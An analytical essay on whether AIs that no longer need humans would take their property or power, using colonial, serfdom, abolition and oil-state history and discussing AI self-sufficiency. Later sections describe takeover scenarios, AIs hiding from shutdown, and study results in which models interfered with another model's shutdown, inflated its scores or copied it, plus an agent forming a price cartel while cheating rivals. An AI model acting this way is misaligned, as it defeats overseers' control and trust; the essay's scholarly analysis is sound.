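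British rule in India is the best example in support of Assadi's argument. The East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and it could not have governed without Indian officials and soldiers. In 1857 its army had about five Indian soldiers for every British one. Hundreds of princes kept their titles and lands under British supervision. Hyderabad's ruler lost his state only in 1948, when newly independent India annexed it, and he kept much of his fortune.

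Events in the 1850s also support Assadi's claim that robbing one owner frightens others. The British annexed several Indian states whose rulers had no natural heir, and took the rich state of Awadh on the grounds that its king governed badly. Resentment at these seizures helped cause the rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and Britain largely stopped annexing their states. The backlash changed British policy because the frightened people included soldiers and landowners whom Britain needed.

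Ordinary taxpayers had less protection. Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, estimated that a famine in 1770 killed as much as a third of its population, although some later estimates are lower. He also reported that the East India Company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. The Company needed taxpayers in general, but that gave it too little reason to keep any particular family alive.

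### Taking some and taking everything

Assadi's claim that conquerors seldom took everything is broadly correct for large farming societies. But the Mongols, the Spanish in Mexico and the British in India lived off what the people they conquered produced, so they had an obvious reason to leave most of them on the land. His best examples of restraint therefore support the argument from need at least as well as they support his argument about property. In Tasmania and Georgia, where newcomers wanted the land and brought their own workers, they took nearly all of it.

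Six cases chosen for their fame can't establish a rule. Places with few inhabitants and a mild climate attracted settlers and were easier to conquer, so the same circumstances could explain both the lack of need and the scale of the losses. New Zealand is a useful further test. Settlers there wanted land much more than labour, but Māori were formidable fighters, and Britain had signed a treaty with Māori chiefs in 1840 that guaranteed their lands. Māori still gradually lost more than 90% of the North Island by 1939, through purchases, confiscations and a court that made communal land easier to sell.

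In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan said that countries often take part of what a weaker people owns, and that this must sometimes be profitable. Assadi agreed, calling Jefferson's plan economically rational, though unjust. He said that after a war humans might end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were owed but still something.

The harm from a partial expropriation would depend on what humans kept. It can be as deadly as a total one if it includes something people can't live without. People who lost nine-tenths of their farmland could starve, as the Tasmanians did when sheep took over their hunting grounds. But if the economy had grown a thousand times larger, people could lose nine-tenths of their shares and still be rich.

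History is more reassuring about deliberate extermination. By 1900 the United States had taken nearly all the Native land it wanted and could have killed the roughly 240,000 Native people who remained. It confined many of them to reservations and tried to erase their cultures, but it also fed some of them at public expense. Once the government had the land, it would have gained almost nothing by killing the former owners, and many Americans would have been appalled.

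### Where the comparison breaks down

Disease caused much of the death toll in the Americas and some of it in Tasmania. AIs would not carry diseases to which humans had no immunity, so colonial death tolls are a poor guide to how many people an AI society would kill by taking their land. Disease also helped the conquerors win. Smallpox killed many of the Aztec capital's defenders before the final siege, and without it Cortés might well have lost.

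Colonial governments also had critics at home. Reynolds notes that Governor Arthur sent his remorseful letters to superiors in London who were increasingly influenced by humanitarian ideas, and that he may have written them partly to please those superiors. In Spain, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas helped persuade the king to issue laws in 1542 that limited forced labour. But such critics often came too late or changed little. Taylor finds that British officials in Tasmania used humanitarian language to describe what they were doing. Humans who commanded AIs could face such critics, but a separate AI society would have them only if some of its members cared about people.

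Conquerors and conquered could marry and have children together. French fur traders married into Native families, who then had reasons to protect the traders and their trade. The Métis people emerged from these marriages. Isabel Moctezuma's Spanish husbands gained from defending her title to her estate. Humans and AIs can't become relatives. Joint ownership of companies might give them some shared interests, but these would be much easier to end than family ties because owners can sell their shares.

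Settlers also needed much the same things as the peoples they displaced. Their sheep ate the same grass as the kangaroos that Aboriginal Australians hunted, and cotton grew best on soil the Cherokees and their neighbours were already farming. AIs would need energy and minerals, but they could perhaps put their machines in deserts or in space. They might then have less reason to take the land people live on, at least until sites in deserts and space became crowded or more expensive to use.

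Finally, humans are building AIs and still control the power stations and chip factories that AIs depend on. Native peoples such as the Tasmanians had no comparable influence over Europeans before the first ships landed. They had not shaped what the settlers were like or written the laws the settlers first lived under.

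## Which political and legal changes rested on needing people

Colonised peoples rarely had a vote in the governments that took their land. People in democracies have votes, courts, schools and pensions, and could use them to protect themselves against AIs or whoever commands AIs. But if they won these things because rulers and employers needed people, they could lose them once machines do the work.

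History only partly supports the idea that the powerful treat people better because they need them. Governments extended the vote and built schools partly because they needed people. But landowners also turned peasants into serfs because they needed their labor, and Britain fought the slave trade while slavery was still very profitable.

### Scarce workers and serfdom

Domar (1969) explains in *The Causes of Slavery* why scarce workers can end up less free. Free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. Suppose land is free and a peasant can grow 10 units of grain a year on it. A landowner who wants to hire him must pay him at least 10, which leaves nothing for the landowner. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can let him keep 4 to live on and take the other 6.

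Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and couldn't support its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land. The land was worth little without peasants, and many were leaving for better soil along the Volga, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

Domar expected the opposite in a crowded country. As the population grows, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave. Owning people then becomes pointless, and they become free "provided they stay poor".

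But the Black Death made workers scarce in Western Europe too, and serfdom didn't return there. Domar admitted that the theory couldn't explain this. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows that scarcity can encourage coercion by raising the value of what workers produce, but can also make coercion harder by giving workers better alternatives.

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) tested the theory on Estonia. Peasants there had few alternatives because German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. A plague in 1710–12 killed an estimated 57% of the population, and hit some manors much harder than others for no apparent local reason. In 1732 landlords were demanding an average of about 27 days' work a week for each *haken*, an area that two to four households farmed. Manors with losses one standard deviation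 above average demanded about two more days, or about five more by an estimate based on recorded plague deaths.

Estonian serfdom ended in 1816–19, well after the population had recovered, and landlords then evicted many peasants. This fits Domar's account, though Raster also mentions revolts and the spread of Enlightenment ideas. Klein and Ogilvie likewise found that economic conditions, alongside politics, helped shape serfdom in Bohemia.

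A separate AI society would have little reason to enslave people if machines could do the work for less than the cost of a slave's food. People would be like the peasants in Domar's crowded country, whom nobody has reason to keep as serfs. The end of serfdom is therefore a poor example of a freedom that people would lose if they were no longer useful. They would be more likely to lose their land than to become serfs again.

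### Abolishing slavery at a loss

Even if free labour would make a country richer, a slave-owner may not want it. By Domar's reasoning, he gains from freeing his slaves only if

*F* − *S* > *w* − *k*

where *F* is what a free worker produces, *S* is what a slave produces, *w* is the free worker's wage and *k* is the cost of keeping a slave. Suppose a free worker produces 12 and earns 8, while a slave produces 9 and costs 4 to keep. The owner makes 4 from the free worker and 5 from the slave, so he keeps the slave. New technology doesn't reliably change his mind. The cotton gin, for example, made American slavery much more profitable.

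Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, while the trade was flourishing. British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Most of the 1.8% was lost business, and naval patrols and diplomacy took only 0.05%. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

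The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition had served British capitalism because the sugar islands were already declining. Kaufmann and Pape regard this theory as discredited. They give most of the credit to Protestant Dissenters, who saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption in English society, and whose support politicians sometimes needed. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research on votes in Parliament over whether to end the expensive patrols, which found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than anything else.

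Self-interest played some part in the abolition of slavery. Slave revolts made plantations less valuable, and members of Parliament whose constituents owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to vote for abolition.

The British case shows that a society can give up a good deal for people who can't force it to. World consumption is roughly 60% of world output. If AI made the economy 33 times larger and people consumed no more than they do now, supporting everybody would take about 1.8% of output, the same share that Britain gave up. But Britain's campaign was the most expensive moral effort by any country that Kaufmann and Pape could find. Rich countries' untied development aid averaged only 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996. For that share to support everybody, the economy would have to be about 260 times larger than it is now. Giving either share would also require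 powerful people or AIs who care about the people being supported.

### Taxpayers and oil

A ruler who lives off taxes needs people to produce something and hand part of it over. Collecting taxes entirely by force is expensive, so rulers have often offered taxpayers a say in government. English kings, for example, summoned parliaments largely because they wanted money for wars.

Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment brought in about 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK. If AI replaced most workers, governments would have to tax companies and machines instead, and would lose one reason to listen to everyone else.

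Oil states are the usual comparison, because a government can fund itself from oil without taxing its people much. The claim that natural wealth leads to bad government is called the resource curse. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy.

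Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, looked at data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. According to Andersen and Ross, they thought earlier studies had confused cause and effect or left out other differences between countries. Ross replies that bad government scares off oil companies, so badly governed countries should, if anything, have less recorded oil. Ross also dates the effect to after the 1970s, when many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. Data covering two centuries could easily hide such a recent effect.

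Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, and others find no such benefit. The evidence from oil is therefore much stronger on whether people without power can gain it than on whether people who have power will lose it.

*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it before they stop needing their citizens. It goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their rulers spend heavily on jobs and services for citizens. The Gulf monarchies have given their citizens money but little power. They haven't tried to save that money by getting rid of citizens, although they still need them as soldiers and officials.

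### Soldiers, revolts and the vote

Governments that want millions of willing soldiers have a reason to offer them something in return. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, including many who had fought without having the vote. The US lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War, after years of complaints that men old enough to die for their country were too young to vote.

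But many people have fought without getting the vote. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but India stayed under British rule. Prussia conscripted men throughout the long period when rich men's votes counted for more than poor men's. And New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without a war. The need for soldiers explains the timing of some reforms better than it explains democracy as a whole. Robot armies would remove one reason to extend rights, but wouldn't by themselves give a government a reason to repeal them.

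The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the vote as a way to prevent revolution. *Liberalism Forever*, by Goldstein and Salib, uses this theory, in which the rich control taxes and the poor can sometimes revolt. Suppose a revolt would be worth 20 a year to the poor but could succeed in only one year out of ten. The rich offer them 50 whenever the danger is high. This averages only 5 a year, because the rich will stop paying as soon as the danger passes, so the poor revolt. Giving the poor the vote solves this commitment problem, because they can then set taxes every year and the rich can't easily take the vote back.

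Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this theory well. Parliament passed it after riots at home and a revolution in France, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted to prevent a revolution. The main rival explanation is competition between parties. In 1867 the Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Fear of revolution also doesn't explain why women won the vote in New Zealand, since nobody expected them to overthrow the government.

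If AI made revolt impossible, the rich would no longer need to make concessions to prevent it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this will happen, because new technology might give ordinary people more powerful weapons. A government that feared those weapons might share power with its citizens, but it would also have more to gain from disarming or attacking them. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AIs with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. The AIs would then hold the bargaining power, and they might have no reason to use it for humans.

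The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that people have power when they can coordinate to fight or withhold work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to organise. Soviet workers could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored them. In France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, strikes in the remaining 20% can still bring the country to a halt. If people kept only the jobs where customers prefer a human, such as personal chef or fitness instructor, a strike would achieve nothing.

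The essay concedes that this theory is hard to disprove, because it predicts that democracy could look healthy until machines had replaced the last essential worker.

### Schools, pensions and school meals

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats mass schooling as a response to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. It also credits investment in education with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work it cites, instead explains mass schooling mainly as a way to teach children obedience. She found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after civil wars for this reason.

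If Paglayan is right, governments would still have a reason to run schools after AI took over people's work, but that reason would be to teach loyalty rather than subjects like chemistry. Parents would also still want their children to learn, and their wishes would matter to governments as long as parents could vote.

Welfare has a similar mixture of causes. Britain began providing school meals in 1906, after the army turned away many unfit volunteers for the Boer War. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance and pensions, hoping to draw workers away from socialism.

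But pensions go mostly to people who have stopped working. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* observes that retired people are the most powerful group in Western countries, although younger people have the jobs and the guns. The essay offers this as a reason for hope, since everyone might prefer to keep the system going. That reason applies less well to AIs, as does Hanson's comparison with retirees, because AIs may not expect to grow old.

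### The falling profit of conquest

Modern states may conquer one another less often because, as *AGI & War* argues, an invader can't easily carry off wealth that depends on people's work. Two political scientists disagree about how strong this protection is. Peter Liberman found that conquering an industrial country could still be profitable if the invader was ruthless enough. From 1941 to 1943, France handed over more than a third of its output to Germany each year, because most French people had to keep working to eat. Stephen Brooks argues that conquest has become less profitable since then, because companies now spread production across many countries and an invader would capture only part of it.

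Other explanations for the decline of conquest don't involve needing people. Nuclear weapons and alliances make conquest dangerous, and most governments now refuse to recognise it. Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 for oil, which takes few workers to extract, and a coalition led by the US drove it out within seven months. The coalition had its own interest in the oil, but Kuwait's safety didn't depend on Iraq needing Kuwaitis.

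If machines did all the work, an invader would no longer need the cooperation that Germany forced from the French. The obstacle Brooks describes would remain until one country could make everything it needed within its own borders. Alliances and nuclear weapons could protect a country for longer, provided its own people still controlled them.

### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that the economy, the state and culture mostly serve people because none of them has been able to run without people.

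In the US, about 60% of output goes to workers and about 70% is spent by consumers. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can afford it, and they have the money because other companies need their work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey most laws without a police officer watching. Ideas and customs last only if people pass them on, so an ideology that killed all its followers would disappear.

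AI could replace people in each of these roles. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide, and a state that kept human checks would fall behind its rivals. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon have, which would leave even more of the work to AI.

Culture might change in ways that people didn't choose. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and models from other companies could later slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

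If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep it in others. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby against limits on AI and advertise to change people's minds. Governments could tax those companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Governments could also restrict manipulative AI content, but this would give them more control over what voters hear.

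This could happen even if every company had good reasons for what it did and every AI did exactly what its owner asked, without plotting against anybody. In the milder version, people stay rich but have little say in what happens, while in the worse one they can no longer afford necessities.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts an intermediate stage in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If these people let the assistants' judgement replace their own, important work could drift away from human values while humans still held the jobs, so employment figures would reveal the problem late.

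*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give voters and courts time to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* also overstates its case by saying that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because" they needed human participation. British voters and politicians kept up their campaign against the slave trade even though it made their country poorer. The need for human participation is one of several things that have kept institutions aligned with human interests, though it may be the hardest to replace.

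### How drift could make an attack cheaper

Gradual disempowerment could make a later attack easier even if nobody had planned one. In the payoff comparison, attackers would lose less production and find recruitment and fighting less difficult. The attack might also damage trust less if AIs had grown used to treating humans as dependents.

But by then people would own less worth taking. Suppose that at first an attacker could seize property worth 60 a year, but would lose 90 through fighting, lost production and everything else. After decades of drift, people own only 5 and the government spends 3 a year supporting them, so an attacker would gain 8 by taking their property and ending that support. An attack would now pay, even with less to gain, because the losses would have fallen to 6.

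An attacker that gained only 2 might not attack, but a small change in its goals or fears could then decide whether people lived. At the start, it would have needed a motive that it valued at more than 30 a year.

Drift could also make an attack less likely if it left people rich and harmless. Gulf citizens are expensive to support and have little power over their rulers, but the rulers seem to have found it easier to keep paying them. How people became dependent may matter less than whether they still have courts, allies or weapons that they control.

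### Whether liberal democracy would adapt

Goldstein and Salib think that people who fear gradual disempowerment underestimate markets and democracy. They compare this fear to that of Karl Marx, who saw low wages and growing concentrations of wealth and predicted a crisis, but wages rose and voters built welfare states. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that jobs like coal mining would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician.

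This is good evidence that people who predict disaster tend to overlook how societies adapt. But in the period when Marx turned out to be wrong, factories needed workers, armies needed soldiers and governments feared revolts. Employers paid more partly because workers could go elsewhere or strike. We can't tell from liberal democracy's success under those conditions how it would do without them.

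Goldstein and Salib's more direct argument is that voters don't want to starve. If AI took most people's jobs, a majority would vote to tax AI and share the money. People would then still be the main customers, and companies would go on making what people wanted. Leaders would also have to please a majority to stay in power. A dictator who depends on five generals can give each of them a fifth of his budget. A leader who needs five million voters can't give each of them much, so building hospitals makes more sense.

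This works as long as votes decide who governs. Today an election also depends on officials to count the votes and on soldiers who won't help the loser stay in office. Goldstein and Salib argue that taking the vote away requires broad consent or a coup, but automated forces could make a coup much easier.

They also reject the comparison with oil states. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political economist Hazem Beblawi's work on such states, but he was describing governments that live off income from abroad and need only a few people to produce it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production.

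That difference is real, but it would protect only people who controlled working machines. A worker on strike withholds his own labour, which nobody else can supply for him, but a pensioner with shares in an AI company can't switch off its data centres, and a government with robot police could seize them. Dorrell also worries that governments dependent on taxes from large technology companies would listen mainly to those companies.

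Goldstein and Salib suggest that even if one company owned all the AI, voters could expropriate it. This undercuts their reply about oil, because the government would then own the source of its revenue, as Gulf governments do. Their best answer is Norway, whose government controls a great deal of oil and is still responsive. Norway was a democracy long before it found the oil, and the evidence on how oil affects existing democracies is mixed, so other democracies might stay responsive too. If so, countries that were democratic before AI replaced their workers would have much better prospects than those that weren't.

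Giving AIs the vote would create another problem: if each AI had one vote and anyone could copy AIs, whoever could buy the most computing power would win elections. Goldstein and Salib consider limiting AIs' total share of the vote, or excluding AIs that only do what their owners want, and would write such rules into constitutions. Those rules could preserve a human majority among voters, but a separate AI society would obey them only if it had a reason to.

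### Rights that outlast the need for them

Some institutions would stop working if people withdrew, while others continue mostly because of law, habit or belief. Most depend on both.

| Institution | Whose cooperation it needs now | What else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | Workers and employers | Very little, if wages disappear |
| Elections | Officials, soldiers and losing candidates | Constitutions and the habit of accepting defeat |
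| Schools | Teachers, and employers who want skills | Parents' wishes and governments' desire for loyalty |
| Pensions | Workers who pay for them | Older voters and family feeling |
| The ban on slavery | Courts and police | Moral belief, and little demand for slaves if machines are cheap |
| Peace between states | Trading partners | Alliances, nuclear weapons and law |

Taxes on wages would fail first, since they would raise nothing without wages. The ban on slavery might last longest, because there would be little reason to break it in an AI economy. It is harder to predict how long elections would last. Automation could replace the soldiers and many of the officials who make elections work, but it wouldn't remove the constitutional requirement to hold them.

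*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests that democracy might survive out of inertia but would be fragile. An institution can last a long time this way when nobody powerful gains by ending it. The British monarchy lost nearly all its power over several centuries but still has its palaces. Humans could likewise end up with a comfortable income and a vote that is only ceremonial.

The American South shows what can happen when somebody powerful does gain from taking the vote away. The constitution had guaranteed Black men the vote since 1870, but the federal government gradually stopped enforcing this. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced rules designed to exclude them. Its planters still needed Black workers, but this didn't protect their right to vote. Black Louisianans regained the vote on a large scale only after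 1965, when a new law banned literacy tests and let the federal government send officials to register voters.

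## Whether AIs could form a self-sufficient and separate society

Being needed will protect humans only until AIs, or the people who command them, can manage without everyone else. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10%. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

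### An economy without people

Companies could build a self-sufficient AI economy without meaning to. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper that classifies large-scale risks from AI, describes a scenario in which companies buy software to advise their managers and find that it can do the managers' jobs. A fully automated company can close a deal faster than one that waits for people to answer, so the automated companies prefer to trade with one another. Companies that keep human workers can't match their prices and fail. Eventually automated firms in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply all of one another's needs, forming a closed loop that Critch and Russell call a "production web".

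Life improves at first, as goods get cheaper and many people who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire. But the companies no longer need human customers, and even their board members can't tell whether the companies are still serving people. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people rely on them for basic needs, so even successfully shutting them down would bring decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

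None of the AIs in this story has to want independence or dislike people. The story is less convincing about ownership, because people presumably still hold shares in these companies and could tell them to leave the farmland alone, unless the boards had completely lost control. The companies would also have to make everything essential themselves. If they still bought one essential part from a factory that people ran, the factory's workers could demand a good deal in return.

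*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes other routes. In one, two AI systems conquer the world and then build a robot economy. The surviving humans don't notice the change because they no longer have any power to investigate. The systems then start using living things, including people, as raw material. In another, robotics companies become self-sufficient by 2029, when their robots can mine and manufacture enough to build more robots. Human executives still command those robots, so the economy is self-sufficient without being an AI society.

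A third scenario challenges Assadi's hope that shared law will protect people. Robots become legal persons, earn wages and win elections. They don't steal anything, but covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, so most people starve. Property law would save only those who owned farmland and kept it.

### What the machines would have to make

Cotra's list of requirements in Planned Obsolescence goes well beyond basic operation. To keep growing, AIs would have to find new materials when a mine ran out and cope with heat and pollution from their own factories. They might also need protection against solar storms. The table lists the main requirements alongside what people still do.

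| What AIs would need | What it involves | What people still do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Pure quartz, wafers, etching machines, factories | Keep the machines working and solve unexpected faults |
| Power | Power stations, lines, transformers, fuel or panels | Build and repair nearly all of it |
| Robots | Motors, batteries, sensors, assembly lines | Run the factories and the supply chain |
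| Raw materials | Mines, refineries, trucks, ports | Most work that isn't repetitive |
| Repairs | Finding the fault and fixing it, wherever it is | Almost everything |
| New technology | Experiments as well as ideas | Most of the physical experiments |

Robots are already common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose by 9% in 2025, and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At 9% a year, the number in use would double in about eight years. Most of these machines repeat a few movements in one place, while people bring them parts and fix them.

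Humanoid robots could in principle take over those other jobs, but there are far fewer of them. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, and the robots used there do little to keep an AI economy running.

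The number of robots could rise quickly. If shipments doubled every year from about 50,000 in 2026, the total shipped since then would pass 10 million in 2033. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, so that growth would fit her forecast fairly well, provided the robots could do those people's work.

Robots can't yet reliably do the physical work that a self-sufficient society of AIs would need. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) says the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. This is real progress, since a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. But a robot with a 56% success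 rate would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 330 attempts. Robots can retry some failed tasks, such as folding a towel, but a mistake while repairing a transformer could be harder to undo.

Robots have similar problems with factory work. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) describes how hard it is for a humanoid to separate two pieces of fabric without stretching or dropping them. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that people are still faster than walking robots in car factories.

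### Bad brains or bad bodies

Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their intelligence. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a good reason to agree, which is that machines have done skilled work when people controlled them. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks.

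Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when it is cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however clever it is. He has also seen that working machines can spread slowly. He visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to go everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't, though the company had grown much bigger.

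Repairs matter even more for a society that has to maintain itself. Suppose robots work for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair, including making the parts, takes 10 hours of robot work. A tenth of all robot work then goes into repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, repairs take up all the robots' work. Today people do the repairs, so a robot can be profitable for a factory long before a population of robots could maintain itself without them.

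AIs might also struggle to run chip factories without humans. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because demand for chips is so high. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Both replies are plausible, but trial and error is slow when one mistake can ruin weeks of production.

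Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow once these problems were solved, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If robots could do all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about every year. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work.

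Getting started would take longer, because few suitable robots and factories exist. Binder expects that electricity generation would take about four years to double even if AI could do all human thinking today. He also says current AI is not close to that level, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Binder argues that a few jobs only people could do wouldn't stop the boom. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers could move to it from the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This is a good argument about growth, but an economy that grew this way would still depend on people. They would be extremely valuable in the payoff comparison, because an attacker who killed them would halt a vastly larger economy.

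The tables also measure purchases in dollars, which can hide how much depends on a single supplier. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI society with plenty of steel and electricity would still have to keep those machines running or learn to build them.

### Work that needs no hands

AIs have advanced much faster at work that people can do from a computer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AIs complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

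At that pace, AIs might soon do most freelance projects of this kind. But the index leaves out all physical work and much of what makes an office job hard, such as dealing with colleagues and clients over several years. Freelance projects also come with instructions, while a self-sufficient society would have to work out for itself what needs doing, for example that its electrical transformers will wear out in ten years and that it should start building replacements now.

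The results suggest that AIs may stop needing people who do desk work, such as architects, before they stop needing people who do physical work, such as electricians. Human bargaining power would then increasingly rest with those who do physical work.

### Force still runs through people

Many weapons now fly without a pilot on board, but they still depend on people. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, more than it needed for an F-16 fighter. Small modern drones need far fewer. In Ukraine, software now does some of the flying, but people still choose most of the targets, and crews launch and repair the drones. Armies also depend on civilian suppliers for batteries, motors and chips, often from other countries.

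Automation will probably reduce this dependence. Binder expects a country with an automated economy to need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. If its output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it four times the production of an otherwise equal rival, so governments would have a strong reason to automate quickly.

A robot army that obeyed a government would not give AIs their own means of force. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, governments replace soldiers with drones and program them to respond automatically when a rival crosses a line. One response sets off another until a war kills almost everyone, even though the drones follow orders throughout. To have their own force, AIs would have to be able to ignore or replace the people giving the orders, and then keep the weapons supplied.

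AIs would also have to stop people from switching them off. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older essay about AIs with roughly human abilities, accepts that people could shut down their servers but still expects the AIs to find somewhere safe, perhaps with the help of human allies. Its main argument is about the number of AIs, since the computers used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

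A large population of AI copies would be an advantage in research or business, but the copies would need electricity. A secret refuge might hide some of them for a while, but it would still rely on outsiders for power and replacement chips.

### Whether groups of AIs form their own rules

AI agents can agree on simple conventions without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and scored points if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group, yet the whole group settled on one name. A minority that always used another name could sometimes change everybody's choice.

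A focal point can emerge this way, but the agents in the experiment had nothing to lose by agreeing. Agents would find it much harder to settle on a rule about who may own land, because some would do better under one rule than another. The experiment also suggests that people, including those with bad intentions, could influence AI conventions by adding a few agents that never switch conventions.

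Other studies have tested whether AIs favour one another. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. GPT-4 chose the product described by an AI 89% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. For papers, the figures were 78% and 61%.

The models may have favored a familiar style of writing, so this doesn't show loyalty. The effect on people could still be similar. If AIs handled most purchases and job applications, people who wrote for themselves would lose business to those who used AI, even if no AI meant to exclude them.

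A more direct test is whether an AI will protect another AI against its instructions. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another model they had dealt with before. Without being asked to protect it, some inflated its scores, interfered with the shutdown or tried to copy it elsewhere, and did so more for models that had cooperated with them. The situations were artificial, and protecting one partner is much less than joining a movement, but the results are a reason not to rely on AIs to supervise each other.

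AIs also cooperate for profit. In early 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a simulation in which several models operated competing vending machines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to match its prices, but it also steered them towards expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself. This looks more like an ordinary cartel than solidarity among AIs. Assadi would probably find it reassuring, since an AI that cheats other AIs may be as willing to join people against AIs as to join AIs against people.

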